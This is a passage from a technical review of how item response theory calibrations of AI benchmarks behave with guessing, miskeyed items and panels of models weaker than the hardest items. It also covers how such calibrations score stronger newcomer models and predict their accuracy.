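| Ability of the model | Information about b, no guessing | Information about b, floor of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to b | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 2 logits below | 0.105 | 0.028 |
| 3 logits below | 0.045 | 0.006 |
| 4 logits below | 0.018 | 0.001 |

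When models are 3 logits below a four-option question, an evaluator needs about eight times as many of them to estimate its difficulty as precisely as that of a question without options. At 4 logits, the factor is about 20. One hundred models that are 3 logits below a four-option question should produce about 29 correct answers, compared with 25 if the question were impossible, and chance alone typically moves the count by four or five.

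A multiple-choice item can therefore behave like an all-fail item even though many models get it right. If 25 or fewer of the 100 models succeed, the likelihood again keeps rising as b grows. An analyst who looks only for items that no model solved will miss these.

Real models do not guess at random, however. If they did, the chance of all 29 of Sharma and colleagues' models missing a given four-option question would be about 1 in 4,200. Even with ten options, it would be only 5%. But 85 of the 513 questions (17%) went unsolved, so the models probably chose the same wrong options on many of them. This is unsurprising, since Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that the models of the time could not reliably answer.

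Fixing c at the guessing rate, which is one divided by the number of options, can also be wrong, because attractive wrong options push the success rate below it. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, tested several restrictions on their item curves, and fixing c at the guessing rate worsened their results the most. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found that a floor improved the fit on at most one of its eight benchmarks, but it scored written replies, so there were no options to guess from.

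### Wrong answer keys

An item can also look very hard because its answer key is wrong. Models that solve the problem then receive a 0. Land and Bikel give an example from a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Two people each eat four apples a day, and the question asks how many they eat in 30 days. The keyed answer is 150, and the correct answer, 240, is not among the options.

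A hard item and an item with a wrong key both produce mostly failures in a weak panel. They differ only as ability rises, when models eventually begin to solve the hard item but match the wrong key less often because they find the right answer more reliably. The 2PL cannot represent this decline, so it makes the miskeyed item look very hard or lowers its estimated discrimination.

Land and Bikel use a four-parameter model, which adds a ceiling d, the chance that an extremely able model will match the key. They fit each item's curve twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and flag the item if d = 0 fits better. They applied this to 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. GPT-5.4 judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had wrong keys, after reviewing arguments from other models for and against each key. This count leaves out items on which either answer was defensible.

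The method needs some models strong enough to solve the genuinely hard items. Land and Bikel acknowledge that a low ceiling may also mean an item is too hard for the best models in the panel. On GPQA Diamond, whose expert-written keys they assume to be correct, the method flagged six of 165 questions. Weak models had answered these almost at random, while stronger ones settled on the same plausible wrong option. An even stronger model might get them right, but without one, there is no way to tell from the answers whether the key or the models are wrong.

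All-fail items never reach this test, because Land and Bikel remove items on which all 108 general-purpose models agree. They inspected by hand the 27 items that all these models got wrong. According to their notes, 22 had wrong keys and five were matters of taste, so none was a sound but difficult question. All 27 came from benchmarks in which the model must pick the best reply to a prompt, and for many of them the keyed answer was a one-sentence reply rather than a complete answer. The proportion of unsound items could be very different on expert examinations or coding tasks, but the result is still a good reason to check an all-fail item before assigning it a high difficulty.

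The hardest items in Paquin and Jain's calibration of MMLU should also be checked for wrong answer keys. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that guesses should be right a quarter of the time. A fitted difficulty of 7.12, far above the ability of every model on the panel, therefore requires either a very flat item response curve or a success rate well below chance, and a wrong key can produce both. Paquin and Jain cite an estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's keys are wrong and repeat their main analysis with this in mind.

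A wrong answer key can make an item look very difficult, and it can also reward models that have memorised the key. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model trained to score other models' replies, matched 78% of the suspect keys on the preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel say this is consistent with the model having seen the benchmark data but doesn't prove it.

Faulty records can show false failures even when the answer key is right. SWE-bench Verified's leaderboard counts a task as unsolved if the agent never attempted it. Bulut found a Gemini 3 Pro run with a reported success rate of 69.6% but a results file that marked all 500 tasks as failed. Bulut removed the run, which would otherwise have counted as evidence from a strong model that every task was hard.

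### Simulations of small and uneven panels

Nobody knows the true difficulties of items in real benchmarks, so researchers use simulations to measure estimation errors directly. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) is the largest such study. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, generated artificial response matrices under three IRT models, and checked how well four estimation methods recovered the known values across 18,000 simulated conditions.

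The four methods were marginal maximum likelihood, MCMC, variational inference and a neural network with separate branches for models and items, which Zhou and colleagues applied to their 12 models. The first two, the classical methods, could become too slow for large benchmarks. The faster methods could handle large benchmarks, but gave unreliable item estimates and rankings when the panel was small or its abilities did not follow a bell curve. Bulut cites the study as showing poor recovery of item parameters with 30 test-takers. Zhou and colleagues, Sun and colleagues (for benchmarks without agents) and Sharma and colleagues all used smaller panels than that.

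Sharma and colleagues saw this instability when they used joint maximum likelihood, which estimates abilities and item parameters together. When they restarted the program from different random values, the median difficulty shifted, although the ranking of the top models and the broad comparisons between subjects stayed the same. Paquin and Jain reject this method because each new model adds another unknown ability, so the errors in the item estimates need not vanish as the panel grows. That objection is weaker when each model answers hundreds of items, because its ability is then fairly well determined.

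Jiang and colleagues' conditions that change only the number of models test the effect of panel size, not range restriction, because a panel of any size can include or lack models near the difficulty of the hardest items. The conditions with uneven abilities are more relevant. If most models are weak and a few are strong, difficulty estimates for the hard items depend on those few, much as they do in a range-restricted panel. But the departures from a bell curve that Jiang and colleagues describe are skew, clusters and multiple peaks, not a panel that stops below the hardest items. The simulated answers also follow IRT formulas exactly, so the study does not test what happens when an item's real response curve has a different shape beyond the panel's range.

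Land and Bikel tested smaller panels by keeping every second, fourth, eighth or sixteenth model in order of ability. Precision among the 100 most suspicious items fell from 98% with all 114 models to 90% with 29 models and 71% with seven. Each smaller panel still ran from weak to strong, so these drops show the effect of having fewer models. Removing the strongest models could lower precision more.

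Jiang and colleagues advise analysts to simulate data from their own fitted model and check how well the method recovers the parameters. Bulut tried this on artificial leaderboards of roughly 27 to 54 runs and found a correlation of 0.96 between true and estimated task difficulties. This looks much better than one would expect from the warning about 30 test-takers, partly because Bulut's model does not estimate discrimination and partly because the simulated difficulties followed the bell curve that the model assumes. A correlation across all tasks also depends mostly on the many tasks of middling difficulty, so it can stay high even when the estimates for the hardest few are badly wrong.

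For range restriction, an analyst should therefore look at the errors for the hardest items separately and repeat the simulation with true difficulties set above the fitted ones. If the program assigned an all-fail item a difficulty of 5.2 because of its prior, a simulation that treats 5.2 as the true value will tend to confirm it. Setting the true value to 8 and refitting the same model shows how large the error could be.

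## Estimating discrimination from a restricted range

An analyst fitting a 2PL model estimates each item's discrimination (a), the steepness of its curve, and its difficulty (b) from the same answers. A weak panel's answers to a hard item cover only the flat lower end of the curve.

Narrowing the range of abilities in a panel lowers an item's correlation with the total score, can change the units of the discrimination parameter *a*, and makes that parameter harder to estimate. People often confuse these effects. A lower correlation or a change of units can make an item look weaker even though its response curve has not changed.

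### Lower correlations

Before IRT, testers measured discrimination by the correlation between success on an item and the total score. This correlation shrinks when the group becomes more alike. Let R be the correlation in the full group, and let u be the restricted group's standard deviation divided by the full group's, which *Direct Selection* calls the u-ratio. The correlation in the restricted group is then

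r = uR / √(1 − R² + u²R²)

If R is 0.5 and the spread is halved, r = 0.25 / √0.8125, or about 0.28. The total scores vary less, but the item variation they don't explain is unchanged.

R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range* gives the same formula solved for R, under the name Thorndike Case 2, so that a researcher can recover the full-range correlation from the restricted one. The correction requires the full group's standard deviation, and for AI benchmarks that group includes models that nobody has built yet.

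The formula also assumes a straight-line relationship with even scatter, which a right-or-wrong item doesn't have. The next table instead shows the correlation between success and ability calculated directly from the 2PL, for two items with a discrimination of 1.

| Panel (average ability 0) | Item with b = 0 | Item with b = 3.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 1 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Standard deviation 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.07 |

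An evaluator who dropped items with low correlations would drop the hard item, even though it separates models around ability 3.9 exactly as well as the other item separates models around 0. Hambleton and Jones wrote in *Comparison of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory* (1993) that such statistics are most useful when the sample resembles the population the test is for. A weak panel does not meet that condition when the test is for a strong new model.

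### A change of units

The 2PL's discrimination does not shrink in this way, but it does depend on the unit of ability. Suppose a panel has mean m and standard deviation s on some reference scale, and the analyst standardises ability within that panel. The parameters become

θ* = (θ − m)/s, a* = sa, b* = (b − m)/s

An item with a = 1 and b = 3 on the reference scale has a = 0.5 and b = 6 on a scale standardized to a panel with mean ability 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The item looks half as discriminating and twice as difficult, but a model at ability 2 on the reference scale is at 4 on the panel's scale, so its predicted chance of success is 27% on both.

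This change multiplies every item's discrimination by the same factor, so it is harmless and easy to recognise in calibrations that share items. If an item's discrimination changes by a very different factor, there must be another cause, such as estimation error or a curve that does not follow the 2PL.

Some authors also build a constant into the formula. Takayama and Shimizu multiply a by 1.702, so their discrimination of 1 corresponds to 1.702 in the formula used here. A reader therefore needs to check both the constant and the spread of the panel before comparing a "high" discrimination in one paper with one in another.

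### How much an answer reveals about discrimination

Even with the units settled, a panel may contain little evidence about a. In the 2PL, the log-probability of an answer changes with a at the rate (θ − b)(y − P), where y is again 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The Fisher information about a is therefore

I(a) = (θ − b)²P(1 − P)

A model's response gives no information about an item's discrimination, a, when the model's ability equals the item's difficulty, because the chance of success is then 50% whatever the discrimination. The information is also close to zero when the model's ability is very far from the item's difficulty, because the result is nearly certain. It peaks about 2.4/a logits above and below the difficulty, where the chance of success is 92% and 8% respectively.

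The best respondents for estimating an item's difficulty are poor ones for estimating its discrimination. Stocking (1988), in *Specifying Optimum Examinees for Item Parameter Estimation in Item Response Theory*, concluded that for a fixed sample size, examinees with widely varying abilities may give better calibrations when a test, such as an adaptive test, depends on accurate estimates for individual items.

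On this formula alone, a weak panel could look adequate, since a model 2.4 logits below an item with a = 1 is at one of the two peaks. But the formula assumes that the analyst already knows b. When b is unknown too, a group of models with identical ability reveals only one number, its chance of success, and many combinations of a and b produce that number. To estimate a, the analyst needs to see how success changes with ability. The information that remains is

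Σ P(1 − P)(θ − θ̄)²

where the sum runs over the panel and θ̄ is its average ability, with each model weighted by P(1 − P). The information now depends on the spread of the panel's abilities, and mainly on the spread among models that have a real chance of success. The table applies this to an item with a = 1.

| Panel of 100 models | Expected number of solvers | Standard error of a |
|---|---|---|
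| Centred on the item, standard deviation 1 | 50 | 0.26 |
| Centred on the item, standard deviation 0.5 | 50 | 0.44 |
| Centred 3.9 logits below, standard deviation 1 | 3 | 0.62 |
| Centred 3.9 logits below, standard deviation 0.5 | 2 | 1.4 |
| All models exactly 3.9 logits below | 2 | Infinite |

With a standard error of 0.62, a true discrimination of 1 is hard to tell apart from 0 or 2. For the panels below the item's difficulty, if the spread in ability is halved, the analyst needs nearly five times as many models for the same precision. The standard errors are also rough when only two or three models solve the item.

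### One solve rate, three different curves

Suppose every panel model has an ability close to 0 and the panel solves an item 2% of the time. The log-odds of success at ability 0 are then −3.9, so the answers establish that a × b is about 3.9 but leave a and b otherwise free. These three curves fit equally well:

| Discrimination | Difficulty | Success at θ = 0 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 | θ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
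| 0.5 | 7.8 | 2% | 3% | 5% | 13% |
| 1 | 3.9 | 2% | 5% | 13% | 53% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 2% | 13% | 53% | 98% |

A model at ability 4 would almost certainly fail the item on the first curve and almost certainly pass it on the last. Testing more models at ability 0, however many, would measure the 2% more accurately but would not show which curve is right.

Adding a few stronger models to the panel only partly helps distinguish the curves. Ten models at ability 1 would give an average of 0.3, 0.5 or 1.3 correct answers, depending on the curve. Even with the steepest curve, all ten would fail about a quarter of the time. Ten models at ability 2 would average 0.5, 1.3 or 5.3 correct answers, which would identify the steepest curve but not reliably separate the other two.

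The trade-off also widens the uncertainty about difficulty. When two of 100 models at ability 0 solve an item, the interval for b is 2.6 to 6.0 if a = 1, as assumed earlier. If a could be anywhere between 0.5 and 2, the interval widens to 1.3 to 12.

Setting the same a for every item, as Sun and colleagues do with their 12-model panel, prevents the estimates from moving along this trade-off. In the example, this means using the middle row. The estimates are stable because of this assumption, but the prediction for a model at ability 4 is badly wrong if the item's true discrimination is 0.5 or 2.

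### Items that only the strongest models solve

Sometimes the estimate of discrimination has no upper limit. Suppose the panel's best model has an ability of 2, the next best has 1.5, and only the best solves the item. If the difficulty is 1.75, halfway between them, a discrimination of a = 1 gives the best model a 56% chance of success and the second best a 56% chance of failure. With a = 10, both chances are 92%, and with a = 100 they are practically 100%. The other models' failures also become more probable, so the fit keeps improving as a rises.

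Statisticians call this separation, and it happens whenever every solver is stronger than every non-solver. The difficulty is then uncertain too, because a vertical step fits the responses perfectly anywhere in the gap between the two groups. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* warns that small panels make such failures more likely.

An ordinary item can end up this way by luck. Suppose exactly one of 12 models solves an item with a true discrimination of 1, and the models' abilities are spaced like a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The solver has a 29% chance of being the strongest model, in which case the estimated discrimination is infinite. It has an 18% chance of being one of the six weakest, in which case the estimate is negative, or zero if the program does not allow negative values. So nearly half of such items get an obviously useless estimate. With 100 models, the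 chance that the only solver is the strongest falls to about 8%.

As with all-fail items, the reported value then depends on the program's stopping point or prior. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* measured how unstable the largest values are by randomly splitting its panel in half and fitting each half separately. The 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other half on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. Adding priors on the item parameters raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

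Both halves covered roughly the same range of ability, so this test measures noise rather than range restriction. But it shows that when items are chosen for high estimated discrimination, many of them will have estimates that are too high. Sharma and colleagues found moderate-to-high discrimination for many questions from Humanity's Last Exam and took this as a sign that the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones effectively. Average accuracy in its subject categories was between 13% and 19%, so on average only about four to six of their 29 models answered a question correctly. With so few correct answers per question, some of the high estimates are probably due to chance.

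### Items that look flat

Guessing, by contrast, lowers the estimate. For a four-option question with a true discrimination of 1, a difficulty of 3.9 and a guessing floor of 25%, the chance of success rises only from 25.6% at ability −1 to 28.9% at ability 1. A 2PL model, which has no guessing floor, gives a discrimination of about 0.08 and a difficulty of about 12 when fitted over that range, so a question that would separate strong models well looks almost worthless.

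Takayama and Shimizu calibrated MMLU by fitting each of its 57 subjects separately, using correct-or-incorrect answers for some models and the probability assigned to the correct option for others. The estimated discrimination was exactly zero for 3,697 of the 14,042 items, so those items have flat curves and no defined difficulty. A shortage of models cannot explain this, since the analysis has about 6,500 ability estimates per subject.

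| Subject | Items | Items with zero discrimination | Median difficulty of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school mathematics | 270 | 121 (45%) | 2.3 |
| Abstract algebra | 100 | 46 (46%) | 2.1 |
| Machine learning | 112 | 52 (46%) | −0.8 |
| Virology | 166 | 66 (40%) | −0.7 |
| High school government and politics | 193 | 5 (3%) | −0.9 |

The results for the two mathematics subjects are what we would expect if the questions were too hard for most of the panel and the models were guessing. Machine learning and virology do not fit this explanation, because the remaining questions in those subjects were fairly easy for the panel. Mislabelled questions are another possible cause, since Hofmann and colleagues found many among items with low discrimination. A low estimate of a could therefore mean that a question is broken and should be deleted, or that it is too hard for the panel and should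 be kept for stronger models.

Items with slopes just above zero can have enormous difficulty estimates, because difficulty is the negative of the curve's intercept divided by its slope. Takayama and Shimizu report that a few of these items dominate the average error of their difficulty estimates, even though the fitted curves can be stable.

### Do IRT parameters depend on the panel at all?

One might object that IRT was designed to avoid this problem. Hambleton and Jones present it as a way for specialists to get item statistics that don't depend on the sample of examinees. On this view, a hard item has one true curve. Removing the strong models from a panel removes points along the curve but doesn't change its shape, just as surveying only short people doesn't change how weight rises with height.

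The objection is right about the true values of a and b, provided that the 2PL is correct and the analyst has put both calibrations in the same units. It also explains why a restricted range does not automatically bias discrimination estimates downwards, as it does with correlations. But it does not make the estimates any more precise. Although the item with the 2% solve rate has only one true curve, the analyst still cannot tell from the panel's answers which curve it is.

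The objection also depends on the curve keeping its assumed shape above the panel. Under the 2PL, the log-odds of success are linear in ability, so an analyst with a weak panel estimates the lower part of the line and extrapolates the rest. Hambleton and Jones themselves say that all such models describe the data incompletely and that what matters is whether they fit well enough to be useful, but an analyst can check the fit only at ability levels where there are respondents.

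Even excellent models may give the expected answer to an item only 60% of the time, perhaps because its wording is ambiguous. Zhou et al. and Land and Bikel both use formulas that allow for such a ceiling. The table compares an ordinary 2PL item with one that has a 60% ceiling, a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty parameter of 3.4.

| Ability | Ordinary item (a = 1, b = 3.9) | Item with a 60% ceiling |
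|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 13% | 12% |
| 4 | 53% | 39% |
| 8 | 98% | 59% |

Up to ability 2, the curves are almost identical. A thousand models at ability 2 would solve the ordinary item about nine more times than the other item, which is less than the typical chance variation in either count. Adding a ceiling to the formula doesn't help if the panel is weak, because the panel provides almost no evidence about where the ceiling is. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found that a four-parameter formula, with both a floor and a ceiling, did not improve on the 2PL for any of its eight benchmarks by a standard measure of fit. That is a good reason to use the 2PL within the ability range of the paper's 192 models, but it doesn't rule out a ceiling that appears only at higher abilities.

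Tasks with several steps can bend the curve in another way. If a model must complete three equally hard steps, its chance of completing each one follows a Rasch curve, and a model at ability 0 completes the whole task 2% of the time, then near that point the task behaves like a 2PL item with a discrimination of about 2.2. Extending that 2PL to ability 4 predicts a 99% success rate, but the true rate is 87%. An analyst with a weak panel would overestimate how well the task discriminates among strong models, because the slope flattens as each step becomes easy.

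A single ability scale may also be inadequate for stronger models. Paquin and Jain fitted separate abilities for science and mathematics questions and for the rest of MMLU, and found a correlation of 0.965 between them, so one number closely approximates both for the open-weight models they studied. But if stronger models differ from each other mainly in reasoning, and weaker ones mainly in knowledge, θ represents different abilities at the two ends of the scale, and an item's slope against θ can change too.

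### Evidence from real models

It is unclear how often discrimination estimates change when strong models are missing. No published study seems to have removed the strongest models from a real AI response matrix, refitted the items and reported how a changed.

The nearest test is in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026), which compares methods, some based on IRT, for predicting a model's full benchmark score from a small selection of questions. Most methods became less accurate when the predictors were built from the weakest 50% or 70% of models and tested on the strongest 30%. This is direct evidence that a restricted range makes predictions worse on real data. But the paper does not report changes in discrimination, and the errors in predicted scores could come from wrong discriminations, wrong difficulties or a poor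 choice of questions.

Studies that check the stability of item estimates usually report difficulty rather than discrimination. *RIDE* (2025) calibrated 2,000 items on 35 models, then added five more, including Qwen2-72B and GPT-4.1-nano. The ranking of items by difficulty barely changed. When only the two weaker new models were added, the rank correlation with the original difficulties was 1.00. This is reassuring about small additions to a panel, but the new models were not chosen to be stronger than all of the original 35. A ranking can also stay the same while the distances between hard items change a lot. The close agreement between the two halves of Paquin and Jain's panel was also for difficulty alone.

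Some evidence suggests that discrimination is a less dependable parameter than difficulty. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) used IRT estimates to select small sets of questions and measured how faithful the results were by rank correlation. Within a language, taking discrimination into account lowered this correlation by about 0.02 on MGSM, a multilingual set of school mathematics problems, and by 0.10 to 0.11 on MMLU questions. When the study carried estimates from one language to another, however, switching to the difficulties from a 2PL model lowered the correlation from 0.877 to 0.795, and adding discrimination lowered it only slightly further, to 0.777. Changing the language is also different from moving to stronger models, so these figures are at most a hint about range restriction.

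The missing test would need only an existing response matrix that includes strong models. An analyst could delete the top models, refit the items, use items of medium difficulty to convert the results to the original scale, and compare the hardest items' discriminations before and after the deletion. Deleting the same number of models at random would show how much of the change came from the smaller panel alone.

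## Scoring a model that is stronger than the panel

Once an evaluator freezes the item parameters, their errors carry over into the scores of new models. These errors largely cancel out for a model of middling ability, because many items are informative about it, but they may not for a model whose ability lies outside the panel's range, because only a few items provide much information about it.

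### One newcomer, two calibrations

Suppose a benchmark has 80 easy items with a well-established difficulty of 0, and 20 hard items that none of 100 panel models with an ability of 0 could solve. Every item has a discrimination of 1. As calculated earlier, a narrow prior puts the difficulty of such all-fail items at 3.4, and a wide one at 5.2. A newcomer then solves 79 of the easy items and 10 of the hard ones. Its estimated ability is the θ at which the expected number of correct answers equals 89:

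80 / (1 + exp(−θ)) + 20 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))) = 89

where b is the difficulty that the calibration assigned to the hard items.

| | Hard items at 3.4 | Hard items at 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer's ability | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| Reported standard error | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Share of the information from hard items | 71% | 91% |
| Ability of a second newcomer that solves 80 easy and 14 hard items | 4.5 | 6.1 |

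The two calibrations give ability estimates for the first newcomer that differ by 1.5 logits, more than three times either standard error, although its answers fit both calibrations almost equally well. Its answers to the hard items show that its ability is close to the difficulty of those items, but not how far that ability or difficulty is from the panel's ability.

The easy items alone cannot give a precise estimate of the model's ability. A score of 79 out of 80 gives an estimate of 4.4 with a standard error of 1.0. One more wrong answer would lower the estimate to 3.7, and a perfect score would give no finite estimate.

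Comparing the two newcomers with each other is safer. The second leads by 0.85 logits in one calibration and 0.99 in the other. Under the Rasch model their order cannot change, because both answered the same items and the second solved more of them. A frozen calibration can therefore rank strong models reasonably well even if its estimate of their lead over the panel is badly wrong. That lead matters for measuring progress between model generations.

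Many scoring programs also put a prior on the newcomer's ability. A bell curve with the panel's mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 lowers the first newcomer's two estimates, from 3.6 to 3.2 and from 5.1 to 4.3. This prior treats the newcomer as a random draw from a population much like the panel, which is a poor assumption for a new frontier model.

Real benchmarks often have too few items near the ability of the best models. Zhou and colleagues calibrated 11 benchmarks and found models with abilities above 3, while even the harder benchmarks could have items with difficulties as low as 1. A model at ability 3 solves an item of difficulty 1 about 88% of the time if the item's discrimination is 1, and the item provides 42% of its maximum information. If the discrimination is 2, the model solves the item 98% of the time, and the item provides only 7% of its maximum.

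Zhou and colleagues also measured how steeply each item's curve rises at the ability of the best model. The values were generally low, and GSM8K had the lowest average. GPQA Diamond and TheoremQA, a set of university-level science problems, had the most room left to measure stronger models. These estimates come from only 12 models, so the exact values are uncertain, but those 12 included the top models discussed here. Even fewer items would be near the level of a later, stronger model.

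### Standard errors that ignore calibration error

The usual standard error of an ability estimate, which comes from the total Fisher information of the items, treats the item parameters as exact. In fact, errors in the difficulties shift the ability estimate by roughly their weighted average:

error in θ ≈ Σ Iⱼδⱼ / Σ Iⱼ

where δⱼ is the error in the difficulty of item j and Iⱼ is the information that the item gives about the newcomer. Most of the weight therefore falls on the items closest to the newcomer's ability, which for an out-of-range model are the ones the panel could hardly calibrate.

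The true standard error also depends on whether the errors in item difficulty are independent. In the second calibration above, the reported standard error is 0.43. If each hard item's difficulty had an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 logit, the true standard error would be only 0.47, because the 20 errors would mostly cancel. If all 20 items shared one error of that size, the true standard error would be 1.0. All-fail items tend to share an error because the same prior gives them all the same difficulty.

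In *The Impact of Fallible Item Parameter Estimates on Latent Trait Recovery*, Cheng and Yuan (2010) derived a corrected standard error for the 2PL by adding a term for calibration error. They tested it in a simulation whose true item parameters came from 40 items of a national mathematics test. The hardest item had a difficulty of only about 0.8, so examinees at ability 2 were above the range of the test. The table gives their results for items calibrated on 2,000 simulated examinees.

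| True ability | Actual spread of estimates | Usual standard error | Corrected standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.81 |

At ability 2, the usual standard error is about a third too small, and much of the shortfall is probably due to the test being easy. When an examinee misses only a few items, one more or one fewer miss changes the estimate a lot, and Cheng and Yuan had to assign an ability of 4 to anyone with a perfect score. Calibration error is probably not the main reason, because the actual spread was also 0.86 when only 200 people calibrated the items. Easy benchmarks cause the same problem when scoring strong AI models, even if the calibration is excellent.

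The correction also needs the variances and covariances of all the item estimates. The program that Cheng and Yuan used reports covariances within an item but not between items, where a shared error would appear. Even a full set of variances and covariances would not capture the error in the example above, because that error comes from the choice of prior, not from sampling. An evaluator can expose it by scoring the new model under several reasonable priors and reporting the range of scores.

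### Adaptive tests and overestimated discrimination

Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that their adaptive test would quickly start giving a new model stronger than the panel the items that every panel model failed, which a frozen calibration cannot distinguish from one another. They recommend updating the calibration regularly with new models.

Item selection causes a further problem. An item's maximum information grows with the square of its discrimination, so the test favours items with a high estimated discrimination, and some of those estimates are high only by luck. Psychometricians call this capitalization on chance. Van der Linden and Glas, in *Cross-validating item parameter estimation in adaptive testing*, explain it as a general risk of choosing a best subset, because the choice tends to favour options that look better than they are due to estimation error.

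Suppose 500 hard items all have a true discrimination of 1 and a difficulty equal to the newcomer's ability, and calibration estimates their discriminations with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.3. If the test uses the 20 items with the highest estimates, their estimated discriminations will average about 1.65. The reported standard error of the newcomer's ability will then be 0.27, when the true discriminations imply 0.45. Choosing the 20 items from a pool of only 50 would give a reported standard error of 0.34, so a larger pool makes the exaggeration worse. A weak panel also makes it worse, because its discrimination estimates have larger errors. The earlier calculations gave a standard error of at least 0.62 for the discrimination of an item 3.9 logits above the average of 100 panel models.

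An inflated discrimination also distorts the ability estimate. A model at ability 4 solves items with difficulty b = 3 and discrimination a = 1 about 73% of the time. If the calibration puts the discrimination at 2, the ability that best fits a 73% success rate is 3.5, so the model appears only half as far above the items as it is. The error is larger when the calibration also underestimates difficulty. A weak panel's data can make items with a = 1 and b = 3.9 look like items with a = 2 and b = 1.9, and the ability estimate for a model at 4 would then be about 2.

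Olea, Barrada and colleagues (2012), in *Computerized Adaptive Testing*, simulated this for an English grammar test, using the 3PL. They varied the number of people in the calibration sample (500, 1,000 or 2,000), the size of the item pool (197 or 788) and the length of the test (20 to 40 items). Over wide ranges of ability, the estimated precision of the adaptive tests was up to 40% too high. The error grew as the pool became larger relative to the test, and discrimination estimates were especially inflated when the calibration sample was small. The error was much smaller for tests made of randomly chosen items.

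AI benchmarks are more exposed to this problem because they have larger item pools relative to test length and smaller calibration samples. The largest pool that Olea and colleagues tried had about 39 items for every item in their shortest test, whereas a 100-item adaptive version of MMLU has about 140 for every item in the test. Their smallest calibration sample was 500 people, while Hofmann and colleagues had 102 models.

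There are two reasons to expect less damage in practice. Hofmann and colleagues put priors on the item parameters, which pull extreme discriminations towards the average. Choosing items with high estimated discrimination also helps, because many of the items it avoids are broken. A 100-item adaptive test on MMLU contained 0.01 mislabelled items on average, compared with 0.75 in a random selection. But these results come from scoring models during pretraining, not models chosen to be stronger than the panel.

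A reported standard error that is too small matters most when it determines the test's length, because the test then stops too early. Hofmann and colleagues demonstrate a test that stops once the reported standard error falls below the average gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard. It needed about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through.

Olea and colleagues review several remedies from human testing. The test can choose items by difficulty alone, or save the items with the highest estimated discrimination for later in the test. In an earlier simulation by Willse, both methods gave essentially unbiased estimates of the information, although matching on difficulty alone makes the ability estimates less precise. The items can also be calibrated twice, with one set of estimates used to select items and the other to score the answers. This reduces the effect of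 chance errors in the estimates but not of range restriction, because both calibrations would lack the same strong models, as the two halves of Paquin and Jain's panel do.

An item with a correctly estimated high discrimination may still tell us little about strong models, because its curve may be steep at a different ability level from theirs. Zhou and colleagues selected 1,000 items in different ways and compared the resulting rankings with one from public contests in which people vote for the better answer. The table shows results for strong models only. A rank agreement of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated.

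| Items used | Variance of the models' scores | Rank agreement (Kendall's τ) |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 0.0010 | 0.24 |
| Random 1,000 | 0.0009 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 with the highest discrimination | 0.0000 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 with the most Fisher information | 0.0030 | 0.90 |

The most discriminating items separated weak models from strong ones but gave the strong models nearly identical scores. Selecting items by Fisher information, which also accounts for difficulty, worked much better. However, the 0.90 figure is limited evidence because it measures agreement with a ranking of only seven models, where one swapped pair gives 0.90. These models also belonged to the calibration panel, so the comparison doesn't show how well Fisher information would select items for a new model stronger than the panel.

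### Predicting the accuracy of stronger models

A much larger experiment tested what happens when the models being scored are stronger than the ones used for calibration. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models on each. Every method had the complete answers of some "source" models, which correspond to the panel. It then estimated each "target" model's accuracy on the full benchmark from only 50 of that model's answers. Zhang and colleagues measured the average absolute error of these estimates in percentage points.

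They divided the models in two ways. In the first, a random 75% were sources and the rest were targets, so both groups covered the same range. In the second, the weakest 50% were sources and the strongest 30% were targets. They repeated each experiment 100 times.

| Method | How it estimates accuracy | Error, same range | Error, stronger targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPW | Average of a random sample, corrected with predictions for the other items | 3.3 | 4.0 |
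| Random sampling | Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| GP-IRT | Mix of P-IRT and weighted anchor points | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| P-IRT | IRT model applied to representative items | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Weighted anchor points | Weighted average of representative items | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Double optimization | Item choice and regression optimized together | 3.0 | 8.2 |
| Random search with regression | Best of 10,000 random samples, then regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
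| Anchor points with regression | Regression on representative items | 3.6 | 13.4 |
| Random sampling with regression | Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Principal component analysis | Filling in missing answers from common patterns | 3.7 | 14.9 |
| Lasso | Regression that selects its own items | 3.6 | 16.6 |

The two best methods in the first experiment, both regressions, were among the worst when the targets were stronger than the panel. Extra answers from the targets hardly helped the regressions. With 200 items instead of 50, regression on a random sample still had an error of 11.1 points, while the error of plain random sampling fell to 2.0. This suggests that the regression error is systematic rather than noise. A likely reason is that the regression learns how answers relate to scores among weak models and pulls its predictions towards their average.

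The IRT methods degraded far less. P-IRT's error rose from 3.5 to 5.1 points and GP-IRT's from 3.3 to 4.7, so both lost their advantage over random sampling but remained usable. The IRT formula probably helps because it makes every predicted chance of success rise towards 100% as ability increases, as roughly happens on most items. With 200 items, their errors on stronger targets fell to 3.0 and 2.5 points, but random sampling was still better.

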